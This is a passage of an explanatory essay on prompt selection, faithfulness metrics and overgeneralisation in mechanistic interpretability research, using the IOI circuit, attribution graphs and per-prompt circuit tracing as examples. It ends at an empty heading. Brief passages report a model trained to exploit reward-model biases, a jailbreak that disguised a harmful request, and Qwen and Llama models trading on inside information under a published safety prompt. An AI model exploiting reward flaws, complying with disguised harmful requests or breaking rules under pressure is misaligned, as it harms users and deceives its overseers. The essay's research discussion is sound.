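# Hand-picked prompts and prompt families in interpretability research: sampling, generalisation and overclaiming

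## What a circuit study measures, and what its prompts stand for

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining, and often altering, the computation inside it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish it from older work that asked why a model made one particular decision, whereas mechanistic work asks how the model solves a whole class of problems. But in an experiment, a researcher picks a sentence, or writes a template that generates many similar sentences, and measures what happens inside one model on those inputs. The researcher then reports on a behaviour, a task, or sometimes language models at large. Whether that wider conclusion follows depends a good deal on the prompts.

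Nearly all the models in these studies are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and updates these vectors layer by layer. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) writes the stream after layer l as h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l). The term a(l) comes from the attention heads, which bring information to each position from earlier ones. No other part of the model moves information between positions. The term f(l) comes from the MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every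 token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Researchers can treat these heads and the MLP layers as the nodes of a graph, with an edge wherever one node's output feeds into another. A circuit is a subgraph that a researcher claims is responsible for some behaviour.

### The Mary and John sentence

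The best-known example of such a behaviour is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a competent model continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task and a circuit for it in GPT-2 Small. Later papers have reused the sentence so often that it is now a canonical prompt, a single example that stands for the behaviour across the literature.

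Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates, which are fixed frames with slots, along the lines of "While A and B were working at the PLACE, B gave an OBJECT to". A is the indirect object and B is the subject. They filled the slots at random from 100 English first names and hand-made lists of places and objects, using only words that GPT-2 treats as one token so that positions line up across sentences. Counting the answer, the names in the Mary and John sentence run Mary, John, John, Mary, which is the order ABBA. Swapping the first two names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to", which has the same answer but the order BABA.

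Each of the 15 templates comes in both orders, which makes 30 frames. There are 9,900 ordered pairs of different names, so the frames generate 297,000 sentences without changing any place or object. These sentences have few distinct structures. Thirteen of the templates end with one person giving the other an object, and the remaining two end with one person speaking to the other after an argument. A prompt family is a set of prompts that a researcher defines by a rule of this kind before examining the model's internals.

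GPT-2 Small does this task well, which is part of the task's appeal. The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's probability still averaged only 49%, because the model also gives probability to other words, which the logit difference ignores.

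### Activation patching

To find out which heads matter, researchers intervene. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another prompt and measures the change in output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model. For IOI the procedure goes like this (the logit differences are invented):

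1. Run the model on a clean prompt, the Mary and John sentence, and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, here "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the right answer is now "John". Record the logit difference, still as Mary minus John.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the value stored in step 1.
4. Work out how far the logit difference moved back towards its clean value. Say it is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −3.5 on the corrupted one and −1.4 in the patched run. The head restored (−1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.3 of the gap.
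5. Repeat for the other 143 heads, and average over many prompt pairs (Zhang and Nanda used 500 prompts).

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this direction denoising. It shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising patches activations from the corrupted prompt into the clean one, and shows which activations are necessary for the behaviour. The two can disagree when, for example, two heads do the same job in parallel. Noising either one then changes nothing, because the other still carries the clean signal. Denoising either head alone changes nothing if a later component needs both at once.

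Patching detects only differences between two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment measures. The corruption in step 2 changes both the indirect object's identity and its position. "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave an apple to" changes only the identity, because the indirect object is still the first name. "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave an apple to" removes the repetition, so patching with it traces whatever depends on a name occurring twice. None of these corruptions will identify the components that establish that a name comes next, because a name should come next in every prompt.

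In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. The result also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the repeated name instead of swapping in the other name, patching identified a different set of heads. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude more generally that a patching result supports no claim about the model's behaviour outside the prompt distribution used to obtain it.

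### The circuit in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching, a variant of activation patching in which the replaced activation travels only along chosen routes. They found 26 heads in seven classes. Duplicate Token Heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads carry this information to the end of the sentence and make later heads attend less to "John". Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The other classes assist these steps, back them up or counteract them. Together, the heads carry out an algorithm that finds the names, discards any that repeats and outputs the one left.

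They then tested the 26 heads together by mean-ablating all the other heads, which means replacing their activations with averages over a reference set. The reference set consisted of prompts from the same template with three different names, like the Alice sentence above. Averaging over these prompts keeps what they have in common (that a name comes next) and removes information about which name repeats. They left the MLP layers on. The circuit's mean logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the difference.

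The paper itself gives reasons for caution about the 87% figure. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads, the logit difference dropped only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before compensated. A smaller circuit without the backup and opposing heads was about as faithful as the full 26-head circuit. A greedy search also found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 logits apart. So a different circuit can score about as well, and a score of 87% does not mean that the circuit contains everything the model uses.

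Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in different ways. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the faithfulness score, in one configuration to a median well above 100%, and ablating at every token position lowered it. BABA prompts scored consistently higher than ABBA prompts. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with an interquartile range of up to 50% and a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The score is a ratio, so it becomes very large when the full model's logit difference on a prompt is close to zero. On their measurements, the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

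### Faithfulness and the Jaccard index

Later papers mostly normalise the score. Let m be the mean logit difference over the dataset, G the full model, C the circuit, and ∅ the empty circuit, meaning the model with every component ablated. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Mueller and colleagues take this form from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still uses it. Suppose the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the empty circuit −1. The negative score means that the model slightly prefers the wrong name when everything is ablated. Faithfulness is then (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

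This value can fall below 0 or above 1, as *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) notes, so it is not a percentage of the behaviour explained. In the same example, a circuit that scores 5 has a faithfulness of 1.2, and one that scores −2 has a faithfulness of −0.2. The 87% from 2022 was calculated without the empty-circuit term, as m(C) / m(G), which would give 0.75 for the example's original circuit. The two versions agree when the empty circuit scores zero. Otherwise, figures from different papers may measure different quantities.

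Faithfulness compares a circuit with its model. The common measure for comparing two circuits with each other is the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges they have between them. If one circuit has 10 edges, another has 8, and they share 6, then they have 12 distinct edges between them and the index is 6 / 12 = 0.5. The scale is a little unintuitive. Two circuits of equal size that score 0.5 share two thirds of their edges, and two random selections of 5% of a model's edges would score about 0.03.

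The index also weights every edge equally, whether it carries most of the effect or almost none. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports that edge overlap and cross-task faithfulness (how well a circuit from one task performs on another) give different results, and recommends cross-task faithfulness for comparing circuits. A low Jaccard index on its own is therefore weak evidence that two circuits work differently.

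### What a claim ranges over

Both numbers describe circuits on a dataset, and what that dataset represents is a separate question. Rai, Geva and Yao point out that circuit studies never specify a task formally and use a dataset instead. A claim based on the Mary and John sentence can be generalised in several ways, and evidence for one generalisation doesn't necessarily support another.

| What varies | Example |
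|---|---|
| Slot fillers | "When Alice and Bob went to the park, Bob gave a book to" |
| Template | "Friends Mary and John found an apple at the store. John gave it to" |
| Variant of the task | "When Mary, John and Alice went to the store, John and Alice gave an apple to" |
| Task | "The key is in box A, the coin is in box B. Box A contains the" |
| Model | The original sentence, in GPT-2 Medium or Llama-3.1 8B |

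Mueller and colleagues keep a private IOI test set with names and objects that do not occur in the public data. A circuit that does well on it has generalised over slot fillers, but this does not show that it generalises at any level further down the table. For arithmetic they use six wordings per pair of numbers, which tests generalisation at the level of templates. Rai, Geva and Yao go one level further, with seven variants of IOI that differ in complexity, syntax or domain, and they cite later work that finds more than one mechanism within IOI. The size of a dataset does not help with any of this, because all 297,000 name-filled IOI sentences are still a sample of 30 frames.

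The population of models that a study samples from is hard even to define. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) argues that the field has no clear principle for what makes a set of language models representative, and that it is unclear what counts as "the same circuit" in another model. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so a head's number in GPT-2 Small does not identify a matching head in another model. Trott suggests five ways components of two models might correspond: by function, by depth in the network, by when in training they appear, by their relations to other components, and by their region of weight space.

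Some features of a circuit can recur across training runs and models while others vary. In nine training runs of each of four small Pythia models, heads that attend to the previous token consistently emerged after about 1,000 steps, but their positions in the model varied much more. In a preliminary study of GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names. Most circuit work does not make such comparisons. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes it as ad hoc interpretation for a fixed task and model.

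Suppose a researcher patches only the sentence about Mary and John, then writes "this circuit identifies the indirect object". That claim covers any pair of names, in any frame and either order, so it generalises over both the slot fillers and the templates. Because "indirect object" is a grammatical term, the claim also covers sentences in which no name repeats, such as "John gave Mary an apple". The circuit's algorithm, however, looks for the name that does not repeat. That name is the indirect object in all 30 frames, but it need not be elsewhere. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the indirect object's name as well, GPT-2 Small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. Finally, the researcher names no model, so readers are left to assume that the claim applies to language models in general.

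Wang and colleagues do name GPT-2 Small, though they too write of "a circuit that identifies indirect objects". They defend narrow, detailed studies by analogy with model organisms in biology, where work on one species is useful beyond that species. That seems a good reason to do such studies and to look for the same structures elsewhere. Their faithfulness experiment supports a narrower claim than the quoted phrase. It used prompts from 15 templates in two name orders, with one of two single-token names repeated. On those prompts, 26 heads of GPT-2 Small keep on average 87% of the logit difference when all other heads are set to their mean values over three-name prompts.

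## Case studies of chosen prompts and examples

A case study explains in as much detail as possible how a model got from one prompt to its output, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged their results over thousands of sentences. The best-known collection of case studies is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model, on tasks such as naming a state capital, writing a rhyming couplet and refusing a harmful request. Its main tool was the attribution graph, which shows the features that contributed to the output for a single prompt and their estimated influence on one another.

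### How an attribution graph is made

A feature is a much smaller unit than an attention head or an MLP layer, and ideally it corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas. Single neurons would be the obvious candidates, but they typically respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore train a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers with units that are easier to interpret. They build the graph from those units (the numbers in step 3 are invented):

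1. Train the second network, a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The training objective favours accurate copies of the MLP outputs and penalises the use of many features at once, so only about a hundred features are active at each token. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million in total.
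2. Fit the replacement to the prompt. Put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers, add an error term wherever its output differs from the original, and hold the attention patterns at the values they took on this prompt. The combined model now gives exactly the original model's output.
3. Calculate the edges. With attention fixed, features affect one another linearly, and an edge is the source feature's activation times the weight that connects it to the target. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, the edge is 2. If all other edges into the "Texas" feature add up to 3, its total input is 5, and "Dallas" supplies 40% of it.
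4. Prune the graph by removing nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The default settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of 10, at the cost of 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain.
5. Read the texts on which each feature is active, give the feature a short label, and group features with related meanings and similar roles into supernodes. Lindsey and colleagues did the grouping by hand, and their published diagrams show supernodes.

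Because of step 2, every attribution graph is specific to its prompt. Attention patterns and errors differ between prompts, so two features that strongly influence each other on one prompt may not do so on another. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges from it further away. They also found that the errors can be large. When they ran the replacement for a small 18-layer model without corrections, its most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. The error terms close this gap for the prompt under study, but two models with identical outputs can still use different mechanisms, so the graph is a hypothesis that researchers have to test on the original model.

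An attribution graph traces the information that attention heads moved between positions, but because the attention patterns are fixed, it also leaves out why the heads moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a made-up acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and they suspect that it acts mainly through the attention patterns. In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads work by changing where later heads attend, so an attribution graph of the Mary and John sentence would presumably miss much of that mechanism.

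### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might identify the state first and then its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues made for this prompt, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote features that make the model output "Austin". Alongside this two-step route, the graph contains a shortcut that connects "Dallas" directly to "Austin" without passing through "Texas".

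They tested the two-step route in the original model by inhibiting one supernode at a time, setting its features to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model's completions were no longer capitals.

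Swapping features between prompts gave more specific evidence. They made a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found a matching structure with California and Sacramento. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". Inhibiting features can change an output just by damaging the model's computation, but it's hard to see how damage would produce the capital of the state whose features they had activated. The swap also worked with places that are not US states, although some needed a stronger intervention.

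When Lindsey and colleagues intervene on the model, they hold activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer match the graph by construction and don't test it. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of the interventions, which removes one opportunity to fit the explanation to the result.

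All this is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents Texas while it processes the Dallas prompt, and that this representation affects the answer. It doesn't show how much the two-step route and the shortcut each contribute, or what happens with a small town instead of Dallas or a wording such as "Dallas is in a state whose capital is". The Oakland graph extends the result to one more city, with the same wording.

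### Existence and prevalence

Lindsey and colleagues are open about how they chose their cases. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even this is hard to quantify precisely. The published examples all come from the successes. They call these examples existence proofs and a biased sample shaped by the limitations of their tools. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but cannot guarantee it. (The paper's introduction is less careful, and states that the model "routinely" reasons in several internal steps.)

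The quarter measures how often the method succeeds, not how often the model uses a particular mechanism. Suppose a researcher traces 100 questions about state capitals, can interpret 25 of the graphs, and finds an intermediate state in all 25. The other 75 prompts may involve the same mechanism or something else, so the mechanism's share of all 100 could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. Studying the 25 readable graphs further will not narrow that range.

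Their work on poems has the same ambiguity. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues found such planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, either the model did not plan or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word. So if every detection was correct, the model planned in anywhere from about half to all of the poems.

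To estimate how common a mechanism is, a researcher has to draw prompts at random from a defined population. Even then, a few successes establish little. If the mechanism is absent from a share f of the population, the chance of finding it on all of n random prompts is (1 − f)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound on f is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five prompts this is 1 − 0.549, or about 0.45. A mechanism missing from 45% of prompts will still appear in all five randomly drawn prompts about one time in twenty.

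| Random prompts, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |

The bound applies only to the population that was sampled. Testing a hundred randomly chosen cities in one template does not bound the failure rate under another wording.

Five hand-picked successes put no lower bound above zero on the success rate. A researcher who tries prompts until five have worked, and then publishes those five, will always end up with five successes unless the true rate is zero. This takes between five and six prompts on average at a success rate of 90%, and 50 at a rate of 10%, but the published graphs could look the same. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the researcher also reports how many prompts they tried and how they selected them.

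### A study that reports its denominator

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, do report these numbers. They used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to do the labelling and grouping in step 5 for graphs from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Without the manual work, they could analyse many more prompts.

One experiment extends the Dallas example to 100 prompts of the form "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is". Fifty prompts use each US state once as the intermediate step, and the other 50 use countries. The automated analysis found a supernode for the right state or country in 97 graphs. Manual checks showed that two of the other three contained the relevant features, which the software had failed to group, and one did not. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activation raised it. This held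 even on prompts the model had answered wrongly, so the presence of the intermediate step does not guarantee a correct answer.

Unlike the single Dallas graph, this is evidence of prevalence, though for a different model. Sampling error hardly matters for the states, since the experiment covers all 50. However, all 100 prompts use essentially one wording, and the published examples are mostly well-known places such as Los Angeles, Toronto and Munich. The grouping software also ignores the edges of the graph, so it can establish that a "Texas" group is present, but not that the group lies on a route from "Dallas" to "Austin". The suppression tests partly make up for this by showing that the group affects the answer.

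The other experiment was an open-ended search. Patel and colleagues made graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia and had another language model, GPT-5.4, score each graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria, such as hidden intermediate concepts and unexpected mechanisms. They used the scores to select ten graphs for manual review and presented two of them as interesting.

For the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", Gemma predicts "Fork". Many features for rivers and streams are active, although the prompt doesn't mention water. The model then continues with "Fork of the Flathead River", which Patel and colleagues take as a sign of planning. A more modest reading is that the river features may simply make "Fork" a likely next word, since "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river. The other prompt is "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes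 won the Academy Award for Best", which Gemma completes with "Animated". The graph contains separate groups for animation, documentaries and other film categories, which appear to be competing continuations.

The search put only ten graphs forward for manual review, and a language model had ranked the rest from short text labels, so 0.2% is not an estimate of how many prompts involve interesting mechanisms. The 1,000 prompts are also not a random sample of Wikipedia. Patel and colleagues kept a position in a text only if Gemma's top prediction was correct, its probability was at most 80%, and the next word was not a stop word such as "the". Only a few percent of candidates passed the selection. Most of these filters make sense for finding graphs worth examining. Because the paper lists them, a reader can work out what the two examples represent, which is not possible with an estimate of "about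 a quarter".

### Labels from the strongest examples

Selection also affects the labels on a graph. Researchers often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Patel and colleagues give their language model five such texts per feature, along with the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. If a feature is active on many thousands of texts, these five come from the extreme end of its range.

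Suppose a feature responds strongly to Texas and weakly to the American South in general. The texts that activate it most are all about Texas, so it gets the label "Texas". On a prompt about Georgia, the feature is weakly active, and a node labelled "Texas" appears in the graph. Step 3 calculates the edges from the feature's activation on the prompt being studied, which may be far lower than its activation on the texts used to label it.

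A feature's label can also depend on which dataset supplied the examples. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score another model's answers during training. In ordinary pretraining text, one of the model's features was active almost exclusively where the text discussed these biases or the fictional study describing them. Lindsey and colleagues then gave the model 100 short questions or statements, formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant. The feature was active on all 100, whatever their subject, but on only one when that format was removed. The label based on pretraining text was not exactly wrong, but it missed the feature's activity in every conversation tested.

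Patel and colleagues checked their feature labels with another language-model test. The model is given a label and ten text snippets, five from the feature's strongest activations and five from other features, and must pick the five that match the label. It scored 85.4%, against 50% by chance. This suggests that the labels describe the strongest activations reasonably well. The test doesn't measure how well they describe weaker activations, because all five matching snippets come from the top of the range. A researcher could test the whole range by drawing snippets at weak, medium and strong activations and scoring the label separately at each level. A label that is accurate only for strong activations could still be useful, provided the feature also activates strongly on the traced prompt.

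### Canonical prompts as samples

A prompt tends to become canonical because the model answers it confidently, its words split conveniently into tokens, and the resulting circuit is fairly easy to interpret. These are sensible reasons to begin with such a prompt, but they also make it a poor sample of the behaviour. Attribution graphs probably add a bias towards prompts where the behaviour depends mainly on features and little on changes in attention, since the graphs do not explain attention.

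Publication may make a prompt even less typical, because later models can encounter it in their training data. Behavioural tests on Qwen 3 and Llama 3 suggest that models can respond differently to a published safety prompt than to its variants. The prompt puts a model under pressure to trade on inside information, and both models broke the rules far more often on the published version than on much shorter versions with the same meaning. Rewordings of about the same length as the original also drew more violations than the short versions, so length may account for some of the difference, and nobody has shown that exposure in training accounts for the rest. Because the tests covered only the models' answers, they give a reason to compare a canonical prompt with fresh rewordings but don't prove that its circuit is unusual.

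The Dallas sentence could develop the same problem. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024, five months before Lindsey and colleagues published their graph, so the model cannot have learned the example from their paper. Newer models may have seen the sentence many times, along with its answer and an explanation of the two steps. Memorisation is therefore a more plausible explanation when they answer "Austin" than it was for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

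### What case studies are good for

A single example can refute a general claim. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line, but they found "rabbit" and "habit" among its candidates at the line break, before it had written the line. When they inhibited "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". In a related test, they suppressed both words and promoted "green" at different tokens, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. This case is enough to reject the claim that the model never plans ahead, however rarely it does so.

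The poem also shows why researchers often need a case study before they can design a larger one. A researcher who expected improvisation would have had little reason to look at the line break, let alone build a prompt family around it. Lindsey and colleagues report that many of their findings surprised them, but admit that this judgement is subjective because they did not preregister hypotheses. Patel and colleagues likewise treat circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses, and note that other groups have since studied planning in its own right.

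Labour used to be a strong argument for studying only a few prompts. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that understanding a graph takes one to two hours when the method works, and longer with follow-up experiments. Anthropic gives the figure as a few hours in a shorter summary of the research. At one to two hours each, 1,000 graphs would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Patel and colleagues' automated labelling costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph, or about $50 for 1,000. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the automatic groups scored as well as the human ones or slightly better in automated tests of interpretability. However, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure of arithmetic circuits, and interventions still need designing and checking. Labour is still a reason to study some mechanisms in only a few prompts, but it is no longer a good reason not to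 report how often a simple intermediate step appears.

A more principled defence is that interpretability explains individual cases and need not generalise. Trott discusses this view using psychology's distinction between idiographic research, which describes an individual case, and nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. He concedes that generalisability would not matter to a purely idiographic field, but argues that interpretability researchers appear to want general results and have named universal circuits as a goal. General results would also save work, because researchers could catalogue recurring circuits and reuse the catalogue. Otherwise, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing.

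Trott considers a related objection, that automated tools make generalisation unnecessary because researchers can analyse each new model from scratch. He replies that they would still need a theory of what makes models similar or different, if only to make sense of the results. His argument concerns models, and he mentions prompts only in a footnote as a further source of variation, but it seems to apply to prompts fairly well. Someone with 1,000 easily produced attribution graphs still has to decide which of them depict the same mechanism, and cataloguing individual cases does not settle that question.

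For some questions, one prompt is the whole population. If a model gives a user dangerous instructions, an investigator may want to know why it answered that request, and a tested graph of that prompt is the right evidence. Lindsey and colleagues analysed a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The prompt disguised the harmful request, and the model did not represent it as harmful until it had begun to answer. They note that jailbreaks are diverse and that the mechanisms behind one may not apply to others. Their graph can explain why this prompt worked, but a developer who wants to prevent jailbreaks in general would need evidence from many more jailbreaks.

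## Tracing the circuit separately for each prompt

Researchers can trace a separate circuit for each prompt in a large designed set and then compare the circuits. This preserves the differences between prompts that averaging hides, and it covers more than the one prompt in a case study. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) did this for IOI in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They conclude that none of the three models has a single circuit for the task.

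### How ACC++ works

Their method, ACC++, refines an earlier one called attention causal communication. It looks for the reasons why an attention head attends where it does. At each token, called the destination, a head divides a total attention weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, called the sources. Leaving aside biases, position encodings and a scaling constant, the head first gives each source s a score based on its residual-stream vector x(s) and the destination's vector x(d):

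score(d, s) = x(d)ᵀ Ω x(s)

Ω is a fixed matrix for each head. A softmax then converts the scores into weights, so the sources compete with one another. A singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions (64 pairs per head in GPT-2 Small), with one direction for the destination and one for the source. Each pair works like a channel through which earlier components can influence the head. And because the residual stream is a sum of what earlier components wrote, every contribution to a score belongs to one component and one channel. Franco and colleagues call such a contribution a signal, and they search for the few signals that matter:

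1. Choose a head and two tokens between which it attends strongly, such as the final "to" and "Mary". Decide whether to look for signals at the destination or at the sources.
2. List the candidates, which are all combinations of an earlier component and a channel.
3. Calculate what each candidate adds to the score of every source. A candidate that raises all the scores equally has no effect on the weights.
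4. Rank the candidates with integrated gradients. This technique scales the scores from zero up to their real values in small steps and adds up each candidate's effect on the attention weight along the way.
5. Remove candidates in order of rank, recalculating the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit.

The threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of sources, or 2.5 times the weight each source would get if the head attended to all of them equally. With 14 sources, it is 0.18. Suppose "Mary" has a score of 3 and the other 13 tokens have 0, which gives "Mary" a weight of 0.61. If the top-ranked signal contributes 1.5 to the score, removing it lowers the weight to 0.26. If the next contributes 1, removing both lowers the weight to 0.11, which is below the threshold, so the search stops with two signals.

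To trace a whole circuit, ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the logit of the correct name. It applies the five steps to the attention heads among them, then to the heads that sent the signals, and so on back to the earliest layers.

The tracing takes a single run of the model on a single prompt. Because it uses no corrupted prompt, the result doesn't depend on a researcher's choice of one, but it does depend on the threshold. Franco and colleagues leave other thresholds to future work. The edges lead only into attention heads, so the circuit explains where heads attend but not how the MLP layers compute their outputs. Attribution graphs have roughly the opposite limitation, since they take the attention patterns as given and don't explain them.

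ACC++ selects signals by their effect on attention, but a signal can affect attention without affecting the model's answer. To check whether the selected signals affect the answer, Franco and colleagues removed or amplified some of them on IOI prompts. This changed the model's performance substantially, and much more than doing the same to random signals.

### 3,000 prompts in three models

Franco and colleagues built a prompt family from 15 sentence templates, each in both name orders (ABBA and BABA), with 100 prompts for each of the 30 combinations. This balance makes it possible to separate the effect of wording from that of name order. They traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly.

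They then treated each circuit as a set of parts and compared every pair of circuits using the Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index). They grouped the circuits with hierarchical clustering, which starts with each circuit in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose members are closest on average. The algorithm does not use the templates, so if circuits from one template end up together, the wording must have affected them.

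Franco and colleagues also call the resulting groups prompt families. "Circuit clusters" is a safer name, because the groups depend on the traced circuits and nobody could have listed their members before tracing the circuits.

Circuits cluster by different properties of the prompt in each model. Each number in the table is the average distance between circuits in the same group, divided by the average distance between all circuits in that model. A value of 0.96 means that circuits in the group are, on average, 4% closer to one another than the model's circuits are overall.

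| Model | Same order, ABBA | Same order, BABA | Same template (range over 15) | Clusters mainly follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.85–0.99 | Name order |
| Pythia-160M | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.78–0.92 | Template |
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94–0.99 | Neither cleanly |

GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M are similar in size and architecture, so a researcher who had studied only one would probably have guessed wrong about the other. The GPT-2 result fits Miller and colleagues' finding that the published IOI circuit scores higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA ones.

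The ratios show weaker separation than the word "clusters" suggests. In GPT-2 Small, circuits with the same name order average about 0.97. Half of all pairs share an order, so pairs with different orders must average about 1.03, a gap of only 6%. The split may well be consistent enough for a clustering algorithm to find, but most of the distance between two circuits comes from something else. Sharing a template has a similar effect to sharing a name order, with an average ratio of 0.94 over the 15 templates.

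In Gemma, circuits from the same template are barely closer to each other than circuits in general. Franco and colleagues infer that Gemma responds to finer details of the prompt than the two properties they varied. Small differences between prompts may instead change which signals ACC++ selects, without much change in how the model solves the task. The distances alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

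### What the distances leave out

Tracing only correct answers suits a study of how models succeed, but it leaves ABBA and BABA prompts unequally represented. Pythia's circuits average 73.6 nodes for ABBA prompts, 84.9 for BABA prompts and 80.3 overall. If the overall figure pools all traced prompts, only about 41% of them were ABBA. In that case, Pythia failed on at least roughly 30% of the ABBA prompts, and the clustering excludes these failures. Name order therefore affects Pythia's accuracy, even though it makes little difference to the circuits behind its correct answers.

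The clusters also depend on how finely the circuits are described. Franco and colleagues tried three levels, with these numbers of possible parts in GPT-2 Small:

- 156 nodes, which are the attention heads and MLP layers;
- 10,296 edges between them;
- 658,944 combinations of an edge and a channel.

The clusters were weakest for nodes and sharpest for combinations of edge and channel, which the table above uses. Different templates seem to use many of the same heads and MLP layers. Finer descriptions reveal real differences in how these parts communicate, but they also make it harder for two circuits to match. If a head sends information to the same later head through channel 4 on one prompt and channel 7 on another, the two circuits share an edge but no combination of edge and channel. The claim that "there is no single circuit" is therefore much stronger for channels than for heads.

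A difference in size can also make two circuits distant from each other. In Gemma, circuits for one template ("After John and Mary went to the PLACE…") contain 140 combinations of edge and channel on average, and those for another ("Friends John and Mary found…") contain 647. Even if the larger circuit contained everything in the smaller one, their Jaccard index would be 140 / 647 = 0.22 and their distance 0.78. Franco and colleagues found something similar when they compared typical circuits from two distant Gemma clusters: the larger had counterparts for many nodes of the smaller, but not the other way round.

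### Representative circuits

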